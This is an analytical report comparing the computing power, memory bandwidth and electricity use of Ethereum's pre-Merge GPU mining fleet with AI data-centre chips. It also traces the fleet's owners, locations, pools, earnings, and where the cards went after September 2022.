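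The fleet was ahead of the data-centre chips in FP32 speed and memory bandwidth. An A100 does 16-bit matrix arithmetic 16 times as fast as FP32, and a V100 about eight times as fast, so if all the data-centre chips are treated as those two models, their combined FP32 speed was about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, a quarter of the fleet's. Their memory bandwidth was roughly 4.6 exabytes per second, compared with 6.6 for the mining cards.

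Epoch AI's newer data suggest its estimate of the installed base may be too high. The estimate grew by the equivalent of 1.2 million A100s between the end of 2021 and the third quarter of 2022. But the shipment figures Epoch AI generated in January 2026 show only 589,000 A100s from January to September 2022, with part of the first quarter missing. One likely reason is that the older method assumes GPU prices fall 30% a year, so the same revenue implies more chips. If the installed base was half as large as estimated, the Ethereum fleet nearly equalled it even in 16-bit arithmetic.

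Neither figure includes Google's own AI chips, the TPUs. AI Impacts put their total at 2.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s in early 2023, which would hardly change the comparison, but this estimate is probably too low. Epoch AI's shipment data include 66,000 TPU v4 chips for the last two months of 2022, and at 275 TFLOP/s each, these alone come to 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

AI Impacts' total for all GPUs in early 2023 and Epoch AI's total for Nvidia's data-centre chips about two years later are both 4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, but they use different kinds of arithmetic. The AI Impacts total is in FP32, at which an H100 counts as 67 TFLOP/s, while Epoch AI's is in 16-bit matrix arithmetic, at which an H100 counts as 989 TFLOP/s. The first total is therefore equivalent to 60 million H100s and the second to 4 million.

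### Beside the data centres of 2026

AI chips overtook the fleet quickly. In the first nine months of 2022, Nvidia shipped about 192,000 H100 equivalents, measured by 8-bit arithmetic, little more than a third of the mining fleet's capacity. In the last quarter of 2023, Nvidia and Google's suppliers shipped about 534,000, as much as the whole fleet. By the end of 2025, the AI chips sold worldwide totaled roughly 20 million H100 equivalents, according to Epoch AI, of which perhaps 16 million were already running.

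| Data-centre computing | H100 equivalents (8-bit) | Ethereum fleet in comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia AI chips shipped, January–September 2022 | 192,000 | 2.8 times as large |
| Nvidia and Google AI chips shipped, October–December 2023 | 534,000 | About equal |
| Largest single data centre, August 2024 | 80,000 | 6.6 times as large |
| All AI chips sold by the end of 2025 | 20 million | 2.7% |
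| Colossus 2, August 2026 | 1.1 million | 48% |

The fleet compares better with AI chips on memory bandwidth. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the combined bandwidth of AI chips shipped between 2022 and the end of 2025 at about 70 million terabytes per second (90% interval 68 to 75 million), based on estimated shipments and each model's rated bandwidth. The Ethereum fleet's 6.6 million terabytes per second is 9% of that, more than three times its share by arithmetic.

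The fleet's share has kept falling. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a listing of recent findings, reports that total computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year. At that pace, the 20 million H100 equivalents of late 2025 would have become about 32 million by mid-2026, and the fleet's share would have fallen to 1.7%.

No single data centre matched the mining fleet's computing power until years after the Merge. Epoch AI dates the first site above the fleet's estimated 530,000 H100 equivalents to March 2026, when Amazon's data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, which the AI company Anthropic uses, reached 690,000. Because the fleet's computing power is uncertain, a single site could have first exceeded it as early as October 2025 or as late as the summer of 2026.

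The largest site by computing capacity is now Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceX's AI business. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that it has 1,112,000 H100 equivalents and 946 megawatts of IT power (the power available to the computers, excluding cooling). Anthropic's New Carlisle site has since passed it in power, at 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). About 80% of such power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

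By McDonald's estimate, the mining rigs were drawing 2.1 gigawatts at the Merge, excluding cooling and grid losses. Colossus 2 can do twice as much 8-bit arithmetic as the fleet could, on less than half the power, which is nearly five times as much per watt. If the mining cards had drawn their full rated power, it would have been about six times as much per watt.

Even so, the miners' cards probably had more memory bandwidth than Colossus 2 has. Epoch AI believes the site uses Nvidia's B200 and B300 chips. A B200 has about 2.3 times an H100's 8-bit speed, so 1,112,000 H100 equivalents would take around 490,000 chips. At 8 terabytes per second each, those chips would have a combined memory bandwidth of 3.9 exabytes per second. The fleet had 1.7 times that.

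The fleet's electricity use would still be sizeable compared with the AI industry's. Epoch AI tracks 99 AI data centres with a total IT power capacity of 15.7 gigawatts, and the mining rigs drew 13% as much. The percentage would be higher if it compared actual consumption, because the figure for the rigs estimates power used, while the data centres typically use only 60 to 80% of their capacity.

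The amount of new AI computing sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, and Epoch AI finds that it has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s. At that rate, Broadcom ships as much 8-bit arithmetic capacity every 24 days as the entire Ethereum fleet had.

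## Who held the cards and what drew them into mining

The combined computing power of Ethereum's GPU fleet was spread over roughly two million machines with hundreds of thousands of owners. The fleet was widely dispersed across machines and places, less so across owners, and hardly at all across the mining pools that handed out the work.

### Machines

The Nanopool data that McDonald collected in late 2021 include the hashrate of about 70,000 active workers a day. Workers below 100 MH/s, which usually had a single card, made up 31% of workers but supplied 3% of the hashrate. Those between 100 and 350 MH/s supplied 22%, and those above 350 MH/s supplied 74%. Reaching 350 MH/s takes six or seven cards at 50 to 60 MH/s each, so the workers in the top group were large rigs or ASICs.

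These shares also give a rough number of machines. About 21% of the workers ran below 50 MH/s and another 10% between 50 and 100. If the two groups averaged 30 and 70 MH/s, small workers as a whole averaged 43 MH/s. They supplied 3% of the hashrate with 31% of the workers, so the average for all workers was about ten times as high:

43 MH/s × 31 ÷ 3 = 444 MH/s

874 million MH/s ÷ 444 MH/s = 2.0 million workers

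Rounding in the 3% figure alone means the number of workers could be anywhere from 1.6 to 2.3 million. With 16 million cards on the network, two million workers would have had an average of eight cards each.

Nanopool may not represent the whole network. Its miners were mostly European, according to the study McDonald used to locate pools, so the sample is weak evidence about farms in Asia. A worker name also doesn't always represent one machine, because some miners apparently gave many machines the same name.

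The number of workers isn't the number of owners, either, because a warehouse with a thousand rigs can produce the same distribution of workers as a thousand strangers with one rig each.

### Owners

The best evidence on owners comes from mining pools' payments to their members, which are on the public ledger. In *Characterizing Ethereum's Mining Power Decentralization at a Deeper Level*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues traced 62 million such payments from 47 pools between July 2015 and April 2020. Five large pools let anyone check whether an account belonged to a member, which allowed the researchers to identify 980,168 accounts. Each account's share of all mining rewards gives its approximate share of the hashrate. In the last two years of the data, the identified accounts covered 77% of the network on average.

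In the week of 4 to 10 April 2020, 81,290 accounts received payments. Only 423 of them, about half a percent, had enough hashrate to expect at least one block a day without a pool. This required 0.0154% of the network's hashrate, which was at most 46 GH/s, or about 1,500 RX 580s, because Ethereum had not yet regained its 2018 peak of 296 TH/s. Another 21,219 accounts could have expected a block no more than once every six months, so they had at most about eight RX 580s each.

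Accounts above the one-block-a-day threshold held 36.2% of the network's hashrate on average in 2020. That was nearly half of the hashrate that could be traced to an account, which made up about three quarters of the total. These large accounts supplied 56.5% of the hashrate of SparkPool, a Chinese pool, but 34.5% of the hashrate of Ethermine, whose members were mostly European. Half of Ethermine's hashrate came from thousands of accounts, but at times from 2018 on, a few accounts, or a few dozen, supplied half of SparkPool's.

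One miner can split income among many accounts, as Zeng and colleagues acknowledge, which would make ownership look more dispersed than it was. A cloud mining company with thousands of customers could make it look more concentrated. Pools also usually wait until a member's balance reaches a minimum before paying, so a weekly count misses many small miners.

The payment data end before the second boom, and the figures for 2022 are much rougher. Flipside Crypto's *Ethereum Flash Bounty*, a user-made analysis of blockchain data, lists 213,533 miners for Ethermine, which mined 29% of that year's blocks. If other pools had as many miners relative to their share of blocks, there were about 740,000 miners in all. Bloomberg's *World's Biggest Ether Mining Firm to Shut Down After the 'Merge'* (2022) reported that as many as one million people had mined ether at one point, but didn't explain where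 the number came from.

On these figures, the average Ethermine miner had about 1,190 MH/s, the output of 20 RTX 3070s. The typical miner probably had far less, because a few large farms raise the average.

No listed company came close to dominating Ethereum mining. HIVE had 6.5 TH/s, or 0.7% of the network just before the Merge, and Hut 8 had bought 1.6 TH/s of GPUs. Merritt, Waters and colleagues (2022), in *State of the Network*, note that few publicly traded companies mined ether, in contrast to Bitcoin. The Block described most of the Ethereum network as small-scale and individual miners. That surely describes most miners, but the 2020 payment data make it doubtful that they supplied most of the hashrate, unless "small-scale" includes farms with hundreds of cards.

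Some owners may not have known that their cards were mining. Criminals have long installed mining programs on other people's computers, though mostly to mine Monero, a coin that suits ordinary CPUs. A hijacked card finds blocks like any other, so nobody can identify it from the ledger or a pool's payments. The Nanopool data provide a loose upper limit on mining by hijacked home PCs. If each PC had one card, it would be among the workers below 100 MH/s, which together supplied 3% of the hashrate and included all the legitimate hobbyists. The limit would not hold if criminals ran many machines under one worker name or broke into servers with several cards.

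### Places

The ledger doesn't record where miners were, but each block has a short free-text field called extraData. Some pools used it to name the server that received the winning guess, such as "ethermine-europe-west3". Miners usually connected to a nearby server to save time, so the server's name is a clue to the miner's region. McDonald found 18 such patterns, which let him assign 42% of all blocks to a region. He assigned another 48% using information about 60 pools, leaving 10% unknown.

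For 15 of those pools, the information came from a 2019 experiment by Silva and colleagues, who set up servers in Portugal, the Czech Republic, Taiwan and the United States and recorded which one received each new block first. One of the two European servers was first for 94% of Nanopool's blocks, and the server in Taiwan was first for 90% of UUPool's. But pools sent out finished blocks from their own servers, so the experiment located those servers more directly than the miners' cards.

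Neumüller used both methods for the Cambridge estimates. Europe's share peaked at nearly 70% in early 2016, and Asia's at nearly 60% at the end of 2019. North America's stayed between about 6% and 18%. From September 2019 to January 2022, Europe's share averaged about 35%, compared with 13% for Bitcoin. *Green NFTs* gives 50% for Europe, 38% for East Asia and 12% for North America, but it relies on the same 2019 experiment, so it isn't an independent check.

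McDonald tried one method that doesn't depend on blocks. Before a rig can connect to a pool, it has to look up the address of the pool's server, and some internet companies log these requests. In May 2021, he checked one company's logs for 46 servers belonging to 11 pools. China accounted for 40% of the requests, the United States for 15%, Brazil for 4%, and Indonesia and Russia for 3% each, with the rest spread across many other countries. The requests show that mining reached well beyond the three regions in the other estimates, but they don't measure hashrate, because a farm and a gaming PC can each send just one.

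### China's ban

China's State Council called for a crackdown on mining on 21 May 2021, one day after Ethereum's hashrate reached a record. As the comparison of hashrate series showed, the network lost about a quarter of its hashrate by early summer. The Block's *Ethereum's hash rate rebounds to new highs during NFT summer* (2021) gives a seven-day average of 465 TH/s at its July low and more than 600 TH/s by 26 August. When Ethereum's hashrate passed its May record in September, Bitcoin's was still 30% below its own record, according to ForkLog.

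Cambridge Judge Business School found that the 38% fall in Bitcoin's hashrate in June 2021 roughly matched China's share before the ban, which suggests that Chinese miners all stopped at once. The same reasoning would give China about a quarter of Ethereum mining, but Ethereum's fall had other causes too. The Block's *Ethereum's hash rate sinks 20% after China's mining shutdown orders* also mentions a wider fall in the cryptocurrency market. Compass Mining reported an analysis of nonces that showed Bitmain's Antminer E3s leaving the network in mid-June, so some of the lost hashrate came from ASICs.

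If China's true share was nearer to the 40% in the address requests, many Chinese miners never stopped or soon started again. CoinDesk (2021) reported in September that miners in China had quietly resumed over the previous months. Others moved their machines abroad. The Block's *Bitcoin, Ethereum hash rates start recovering as Chinese miners redeploy overseas* reported that the Russian hosting company BitRiver had signed contracts with Chinese clients for 150 megawatts, but the article did not separate Bitcoin machines from Ethereum ones.

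Neumüller found that as Asia's share fell, the share of blocks with no identifiable region rose, so the location data became less reliable. Miners may have left Asia, or they may have stayed and switched to pools that didn't reveal their location. Hiveon, the maker of HiveOS, states in its *Reflection and Forecast* that its Chinese community doubled from 2021 to 2022 and made up the majority of its active miners, and that the average Chinese miner had five times as many devices as miners elsewhere. These are a company's claims about its own customers and may describe the months after the Merge, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that mining had left China.

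### Pools

Five pools or large miners found almost two thirds of all blocks in 2022. Flipside Crypto's figures run from January to early September.

| Pool | Share of blocks |
|---|---|
| Ethermine | 29.0% |
| F2Pool | 14.1% |
| Hiveon | 10.5% |
| 2Miners | 5.8% |
| Unnamed | 5.2% |

The analysis counts accounts, so a pool that used several could be larger than it appears. *Decentralization in Bitcoin and Ethereum Networks* (2018) had already found that three miners or pools held 61% of Ethereum's hashrate in an average week.

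A pool had little power over its members' cards. It sent each rig a hash of the block's contents and a target, and the rig sent back nonces. The pool decided which transactions went into the block and which chain to extend, so a few pools acting together could have censored or reversed payments. But they could not have switched the cards to other work, such as rendering, because the mining program didn't accept such jobs. The maker of a rig's operating software had more technical control than any pool. Hiveon's HiveOS, for example, ran the whole machine and could install updates over the internet. Hiveon counted 4.5 million connected devices at the end of 2022, including ASICs.

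Researchers disagreed about whether members could restrain a pool. *Decentralization in Bitcoin and Ethereum Networks* rejects the idea for lack of empirical support. Li, Palanisamy and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Consensus Measurement of Individual-level Decentralization in Blockchains*, argue that miners can stop an attack by withdrawing from the pools involved. The payment data show that many miners changed pools, but not that they did so to prevent an attack. Accounts that had used more than one pool held at least 39% of the hashrate in 2020. Between February and July 2016, miners who used both DwarfPool and Ethermine went from supplying 12.8% of the network's hashrate through DwarfPool to 6.7%, and from almost none through Ethermine to 4%.

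SparkPool's closure was a much larger test. In late September 2021, it was the second-largest pool, with about 142 TH/s, or 22% of the network, according to CoinDesk. The Block's *China-based Ethereum mining pool Sparkpool shuts down all services* reported that it would stop serving all customers, in China and abroad, by the end of the month. The network grew from about 645 TH/s at the time to 747 TH/s five weeks later, so most of SparkPool's miners must have found another pool, unless an improbable amount of new hardware replaced them. McDonald found that F2Pool's share jumped from about 8% to nearly 25% after China's second ban that September. He suggests that large farms leaving China may have caused this, but SparkPool's closure could explain it equally well.

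Pools offered a steady income, and Zeng and colleagues suggest that miners who could have mined alone also valued having somebody else run the network software. These miners could replace one pool with another, and in 2020 almost all of their hashrate belonged to accounts that had used several. Before the Merge, ForkLog's *Largest Ethereum mining pool will not back PoW forks of the network* reported that the operator of Ethermine would switch off its mining servers and refuse to support any rival version of Ethereum. Its members could still choose what to do next.

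### What a card earned

Ethereum paid miners for hashes, with no contracts or minimum hours, so an owner could stop at any moment. The payment can therefore be read as a market price for interruptible time on a graphics card.

In September 2022, miners were earning around $20 million a day, according to The Block. With the 874 TH/s that Kiffer and colleagues recorded that month:

$20 million ÷ 874 million MH/s = 2.29 cents per MH/s per day

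2.29 cents × 60 = $1.37 per RTX 3070 equivalent per day

Reported earnings for individual cards agree with this estimate. Tom's Hardware reported that before the Merge an RTX 3080 grossed around $2.30 a day and an RTX 3090 around $2.80. The cards ran at 98 and 121 MH/s, so they earned $1.41 and $1.39 a day per 60 MH/s. Tom's Hardware used data from NiceHash, a marketplace where buyers pay miners for hashrate, so this check doesn't just repeat the earlier division.

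A 60 MH/s card earned about 5.7 cents an hour. At the efficiency McDonald estimates for the Merge, it drew 125 watts, or about 143 watts at the wall with its share of the rig and power supply. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity cost 34 cents a day, leaving about $1.03 to pay for the hardware, the pool's fee and the owner's effort.

A year earlier, mining had paid several times as much. *GPU Prices and Cryptocurrency Returns* (Wilson, 2022) lists $7.42 a day for an RTX 3070 on 2 September 2021, a figure taken from a mining website. This looks high, because the paper's figures imply an ether price of about $3,800, and at that price block rewards would have earned such a card only about $5 a day. Fees would have had to add the other $2.40 or so, but an upgrade that August had begun destroying a large part of every fee instead of paying it to miners.

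### How fast the hashrate followed the money

The table includes only block rewards, so that all dates are comparable. It uses 13,300 ETH a day for 2020 and 2021 and 12,660 for 2022, when blocks were produced slightly more slowly. Hashrates for the two middle dates of 2021 are approximate.

| Date | Ether price | Block rewards per day | Hashrate (TH/s) | Per RTX 3070 equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
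| Late 2020 | $600 | $8 million | 285 | $1.68 |
| Early May 2021 | $3,100 | $41 million | 550 | $4.50 |
| 2 September 2021 | $3,800 | $51 million | 630 | $4.80 |
| 13 May 2022 | $2,000 | $25 million | 1,127 | $1.35 |
| 7 September 2022 | $1,600 | $20 million | 874 | $1.39 |

*Green NFTs* gives total mining revenue for early May 2021 as $58.9 million a day, including about $18 million in fees. An RTX 3070 equivalent was earning $6.43 a day, fees included.

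Over the first four months of 2021, block rewards grew fivefold in dollars while the hashrate did not quite double. Ether's price peaked at about $4,800 in November 2021, but the hashrate kept growing until it peaked six months later, when ether had lost more than half its value.

*Green NFTs* models mining as a market that anyone can enter, in which miners quickly add hardware until their costs equal their revenue. In the table, income per card fell back to roughly its late-2020 level, as the model predicts, but more slowly, over about 17 months. During that time, miners who already had cards earned far more than they spent on electricity.

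The supply of cards seems to have been the main limit on the network's growth. The network added about 66 TH/s a month from January to April 2021 and again from late August to early November, then about 60 TH/s a month until May 2022. Each month's growth was equivalent to about a million RTX 3070s. Income per card varied more than threefold over this time, yet the growth rate barely changed, as one would expect if miners were taking about as many cards as they could get. The evidence is imperfect because the figures come from different series and include old and relocated machines that owners switched back on.

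Wilson found that new RTX 30 cards sold for 154 to 257% of their launch price on the resale site StockX in the summer of 2021. An RTX 3070, which launched at $499, cost $1,103 there. Mining earned $5 to $7.42 a day before electricity, which would repay the resale price in five to seven months and the launch price in two to three. Much of the extra mining revenue therefore went to whoever sold the card, without adding any hashrate.

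Wilson also tested whether card prices followed ether's price from day to day. A 1% rise in ether's price came with a 0.22% rise in the price of an RTX 3080 and a 0.19% rise for an RTX 3060 Ti, the two cheapest cards per MH/s. He found no significant link for the RTX 3070 or 3090. Even for the RTX 3080, ether's price explained only about 8% of the daily price changes, so this is modest evidence that miners were setting the price.

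Delivery times added to the delay. The Block reported that BIT Mining paid $30 million in February 2021 for 2,000 Ethereum mining machines due to arrive over the rest of the year. Machines ordered when ether was expensive could still be adding hashrate after its price had fallen.

Electricity prices mattered less. At September 2022 income, an efficient card could cover its electricity at up to about 40 cents per kilowatt-hour, well above the average industrial prices of 8 to 14 cents that *Green NFTs* gives for North America, East Asia and Europe. For the rig of RX 580s described earlier, the limit was about 21 cents, low enough to exclude some European households that year. Neumüller suggests that these wide margins help explain why Europe, where power is relatively expensive, had a much larger share of Ethereum mining than of Bitcoin mining.

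Wide margins also meant that cards left mining slowly when revenue fell, since owners who had already paid for them only needed to cover the electricity. Some miners weren't trying to make money each day. One hobbyist, who paid about 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, told The Block they had kept 99% of the ether they mined and planned to sell their cards later, preferably when demand for mining hardware recovered.

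## Where the cards went after September 2022

The Merge ended payments to miners of about $20 million a day, but the cards still worked. Their owners could mine other coins with them, sell them, put them in a gaming PC or switch them off. A week before the Merge, Harper and Vera estimated for the mining company Luxor that other coins could absorb 139 TH/s, about 16% of Ethereum's hashrate, and would have no room for the other 84%.

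### The reasoning behind the forecast

As on Ethereum, the miners of these coins share a roughly fixed daily payment, so a coin can take on more cards only until the average miner's share just covers the electricity:

break-even hashrate = the coin's daily payments to miners ÷ daily electricity cost per MH/s

Harper and Vera assumed hardware that used 2.55 watts per MH/s and electricity at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, so running 1 MH/s for a day cost 0.367 cents. Their limit for Ethereum Classic with electricity at 3 cents was 282 TH/s, which implies that the coin was paying miners about $518,000 a day. At 6 cents, the same money supports half as much:

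$518,000 ÷ 0.367 cents per MH/s = 141 million MH/s, or 141 TH/s

Ethereum Classic already had about 50 TH/s, so it had room for about 91 TH/s more. That leaves 48 TH/s of the forecast for Ravencoin and Ergo, two smaller coins mined on graphics cards. The dozens of other coins in the analysis could take on only 0.7 TH/s combined.

The limit depends heavily on the price of electricity. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, Ethereum Classic would have had room for only about 35 TH/s. The forecast was therefore that home miners, most of whom pay household rates, would drop out first. The limit depends just as much on the coin's price. According to The Block, Ethereum Classic had risen by as much as 140% since mid-July, and at the July price it would have had room for far less hashrate.

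### The first days

Far more hashrate moved to Ethereum Classic than the forecast allowed for. The network reached 308 TH/s on the day of the Merge, according to Kiffer and colleagues, which is above the level at which miners would break even with electricity at 3 cents per kilowatt-hour. If miners were still earning a total of $518,000 a day, an RTX 3070 equivalent earned 10 cents a day there, compared with $1.37 on Ethereum the week before. Electricity for that much hashrate on average hardware cost 11 cents a day at the 3-cent rate.

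Luxor's chief operating officer, Ethan Vera, reached the same conclusion that day. The Block's *GPU miners left searching for profit post Merge* (2022) quotes him as writing that even new hardware with electricity priced below 3 cents could not mine Ethereum Classic at a profit. He estimated that 20 to 30% of miners had already shut down altogether.

The day after the Merge, Tom's Hardware's *GPU Mining No Longer Profitable After Ethereum Merge* (2022) listed the mining income of 21 current cards with electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Five made a profit, at most 6 cents a day. An RTX 3090 made 4 cents a day, so it would have needed 61 years to earn back its eBay price of $897. Two days later, almost every card was losing money, most of them at least 10 cents a day.

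The sudden arrivals disrupted some of the smaller networks. Ergo's difficulty rose sharply when large miners joined and was slow to adjust, which made mining it very unprofitable for long periods, until its developers changed the rules. EthereumPoW and Ethereum Fair, two new copies of Ethereum that kept proof of work, started with extremely low difficulty. Kiffer and colleagues found that a handful of miners collected unusually high rewards for the first 25 hours on one and the first two hours on the other.

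### How much hashrate moved

Coins use different mining algorithms, so their hashrates can't be added directly. In the time an RTX 3090 makes one Ethash guess, it could make 2.27 guesses on Ergo's algorithm or 0.41 on Ravencoin's. Kiffer and colleagues collected these ratios for the twelve cards that mining guides recommended, then divided each coin's hashrate by the ratio to get its Ethash equivalent.

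They did this once with the median ratio for the twelve cards and once with the highest. The highest gives a minimum, because it assumes that every card that moved to a coin was the model best suited to it. For Ergo, the median was 1.94 and the highest was 2.45:

149.4 − 26.1 = 123.3 TH/s gained on Ergo

123.3 ÷ 1.94 = 63.5 TH/s of Ethash (median)

123.3 ÷ 2.45 = 50.3 TH/s of Ethash (minimum)

| Coin | 7 September (TH/s) | 15 September (TH/s) | Minimum gain (Ethash TH/s) | Median gain (Ethash TH/s) |
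|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum Classic | 49.7 | 308.0 | 226.6 | 258.3 |
| Ergo | 26.1 | 149.4 | 50.3 | 63.5 |
| EthereumPoW | – | 46.2 | 46.2 | 46.2 |
| Ravencoin | 3.8 | 18.8 | 21.7 | 31.2 |
| Ethereum Fair | – | 5.9 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Others | – | – | 7.4 | 13.0 |
| Total | – | – | 358.1 | 418.1 |

The minimum total is 41% of the 874 TH/s that Ethereum had a week before the Merge, and the median total is 48%.

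The peak leveled off within a few days, and the hashrate then declined slowly for five months. On 1 March 2023, the five main networks still had 116 TH/s more than on 1 September 2022, equivalent to 1.9 million RTX 3070s. Kiffer and colleagues estimated that at least 12% of Ethereum's hashrate remained, or 14% using median ratios.

Luxor's forecast of 16% was much too low for the first day but close to the level five months later. Some of that accuracy was luck, since the forecast used coin prices from early September. The reasoning still seems sound, because miners can run at a loss for a while but electricity costs eventually drive most of them out.

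By then, income per guess had settled 87.7% below what Ethereum used to pay. An RTX 3070 equivalent that had earned $1.37 a day would have earned about 17 cents. The efficient card described in the previous section used 3.4 kilowatt-hours a day, so at that income it covered its electricity bill only where power cost less than about 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. Kiffer and colleagues found forum posts from people who kept mining because they expected prices to rise, used the heat at home or believed in the coin, though the researchers call this evidence anecdotal.

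### How firm the 41% and 12% are

Both figures probably understate how much hashrate moved. Kiffer and colleagues used the highest ratios, looked only at the 100 largest proof-of-work coins, and kept only those with a visible jump. They also measured net gains, so if some of Ethereum Classic's existing miners quit when their income collapsed, more hashrate arrived than they measured.

The 41% depends on how long the peak lasted, however. A chart on DSHR's Blog shows Ethereum Classic peaking at about 225 TH/s instead of 308, perhaps because it averages over a longer period. With that figure, the minimum falls from 41% to 33%. Vera estimated that 20 to 30% of miners had shut down, which would leave 70 to 80% still running, but this was a first-day impression and apparently counted miners instead of hashrate.

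ASICs are a bigger problem for tracking graphics cards, because an Ethash ASIC could move to Ethereum Classic or one of the new copies of Ethereum, where its hashrate looked the same as that of a group of cards. Ethereum Classic's later hashrate suggests that ASICs supplied at most about 15% of Ethereum's hashrate, or 131 TH/s. If ASICs supplied that much and all of them moved, graphics cards accounted for 227 of the 358 TH/s, and only 31% of the cards' hashrate moved to another coin on the first day.

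The 116 TH/s that remained in March 2023 was spread over all five main networks. ASICs could in principle have supplied all the hashrate on Ethereum Classic and the two new copies of Ethereum. They could not mine Ergo or Ravencoin, so the 72 TH/s those two gained at the peak must have come from graphics cards. If the two coins kept 30% of their peak gain, as the five main networks did on average, they accounted for about 22 of the 116 TH/s. At 50 MH/s each, that is about 430,000 cards. If no ASICs had moved, the median estimate of 14% would mean about 2.4 million cards. Either way, the great majority of the 16 million or so cards on Ethereum before the Merge had stopped mining.

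### A weekly count

A Reddit user called RxBrad published a weekly count of former Ethereum miners on other coins. On DSHR's Blog, David Rosenthal quotes the count for the fourth week after the Merge, when 23.29% were still mining, down from 24.88% the week before. The count describes the difference as about 232,000 RTX 3070 equivalents, or 33,000 a day. These figures imply the size of the original fleet:

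24.88% − 23.29% = 1.59%

232,000 ÷ 0.0159 = 14.6 million RTX 3070 equivalents

At 60 MH/s each, 14.6 million cards produce 875 TH/s, almost exactly Ethereum's hashrate before the Merge. RxBrad evidently divided that hashrate by the speed of an RTX 3070, so the count adds no evidence about how many cards there were, though it does show how quickly they left.

About 3.4 million RTX 3070 equivalents were still mining in mid-October, 2.3 million of them on Ethash coins and 1.1 million on others. During the week, the Ethash coins lost cards while the others gained slightly. If mining had kept falling by 33,000 equivalents a day, it would have stopped by late January, but Kiffer and colleagues found well over a million equivalents still running in March, so the decline must have slowed.

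| Date | Share of Ethereum's hashrate on other coins | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 15 September 2022 | 41% (minimum), 48% (median) | Kiffer and colleagues |
| Early October 2022 | 24.9% | RxBrad, on DSHR's Blog |
| Mid-October 2022 | 23.3% | RxBrad, on DSHR's Blog |
| 1 March 2023 | 12% (minimum), 14% (median) | Kiffer and colleagues |

RxBrad also calculated that no coin was profitable with electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, even counting only the card's own power use. At 5 cents, only 14% of the remaining mining was on profitable coins. Rosenthal objects that this calculation still overstates profits because it leaves out the cards' falling value.

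### Sale and storage

Miners had started selling before the Merge. Harper knew of many who sold their rigs in the summer of 2022 to get out before the rush. He also found that card prices kept falling that summer even when mining income recovered. In 2021, by contrast, card prices had followed mining income down. Income per unit of hashrate fell 47% between May and June of that year, and the price of an RTX 3070 fell 9% in June and 18% in July.

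By early September, the average RTX 3090 on eBay cost 68% less than a year earlier, according to Harper and Vera. Just after the Merge, Tom's Hardware found the RTX 3070 at $430. A new one had cost $1,103 in the summer of 2021.

Harper expected card prices to fall another 25% by the end of 2022, with a best case of 15% and a worst case of 50%. A 25% drop would have taken about $108 off the value of an RTX 3070 in storage. Harper and Vera thought some miners would keep their rigs anyway, in case other coins became more profitable. Tom's Hardware advised mining farms against keeping theirs, since they would have to pay for warehouse space and staff.

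If 16 million cards were mining before the Merge and 77% had stopped by mid-October, roughly 12 million had become available for other uses. The industry shipped about that many new desktop cards in an average quarter of 2021. If miners had put them all up for sale at once, the supply of cards would have doubled for three months.

Nobody tracked what happened to most of these cards. Falling prices don't show how many miners sold, because the chip shortage was also ending and a new generation of cards was about to appear. Resale sites record the model and the price but usually not whether the card had been used for mining. Some gamers who had mined in their spare time stopped mining and kept their cards. One commenter under the Tom's Hardware article said they had already earned back the cost of their cards and planned to put an RTX 3080 in their own PC.

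Buyers also disagreed about what a used mining card was worth. In the same comments, two readers debated the wear on these cards without giving failure rates. One argued that farms had worn the cards out by running the memory at up to 110°C. The other replied that miners had lowered the voltage to save power, which is easier on the processor, but agreed that they ran the memory hard.

### Power and space for Bitcoin

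The cards were no use for mining Bitcoin, but Bitcoin miners could use the space and electricity that the cards had taken up. Bitcoin's difficulty rose 13.6% in two weeks in the autumn of 2022, according to a Bloomberg article quoted on DSHR's Blog. Ethan Vera told Bloomberg that space for Bitcoin machines had been scarce, and that the end of Ethereum mining let owners plug in idle machines. He estimated that about 4% of Bitcoin's computing power had come from former Ethereum operations in those two weeks.

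Rosenthal's own estimate is much higher. He starts from Bloomberg's statement that Ethereum mining had used about half as much energy as Bitcoin mining. About 75% of Ethereum mining had stopped, which saved energy equal to 37.5% of Bitcoin's consumption. But Bitcoin's hashrate had grown by about 20%, so he subtracts 20% and gets a net saving of 17.5% of Bitcoin's consumption, or 35% of Ethereum's.

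This calculation attributes all of Bitcoin's growth to the Merge, but the same Bloomberg article also cites cooler weather in Europe and the United States, which meant fewer power cuts for miners. Vera's figure of 4% of Bitcoin's computing power would correspond to about 8% of Ethereum's former electricity use, or roughly 200 megawatts, which would make the net saving 67%. That figure is a guess from a company that served both kinds of miners, and it covers only two weeks, so the true saving could be between the two estimates.

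### HIVE's 38,000 cards

A few listed companies published what they did with their cards, and HIVE gave the most detail. It had been one of the largest public Ethereum miners, with 7,675 ETH in the second quarter of 2022, according to Blockworks. At the mid-May price of $2,000, that was worth about $15 million. After the Merge, HIVE needed a new use for 38,000 Nvidia cards.

HIVE's cards were Nvidia workstation and server models, not gaming cards. *GPUs Fuel the AI Arms Race*, Sharp's newsletter for HIVE, lists more than 20,000 RTX A4000s, 12,000 A5000s, 4,000 A40s and 400 A6000s. These models have between 16 and 48 GB of memory, so HIVE was in a much better position than most miners.

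The 38,000 cards also seem to be only part of HIVE's former mining hardware. Their memory bandwidth implies a combined Ethash speed of about 2.6 TH/s. HIVE had 6.5 TH/s before the Merge, so more than half of its hashrate must have come from other hardware.

Renting out the cards began slowly. In the first three months of 2023, 500 of the 38,000 cards (1.3%) earned $230,000, according to CoinDesk's *Crypto Miner Hive Blockchain Touts Privacy of AI Models* (2023). Some of the others mined smaller coins. The rented cards earned about $5.11 each per day, two to four times what they would have earned mining Ethereum at September 2022 rates, which were about $1.25 a day for an A4000 and $2.15 for an A5000.

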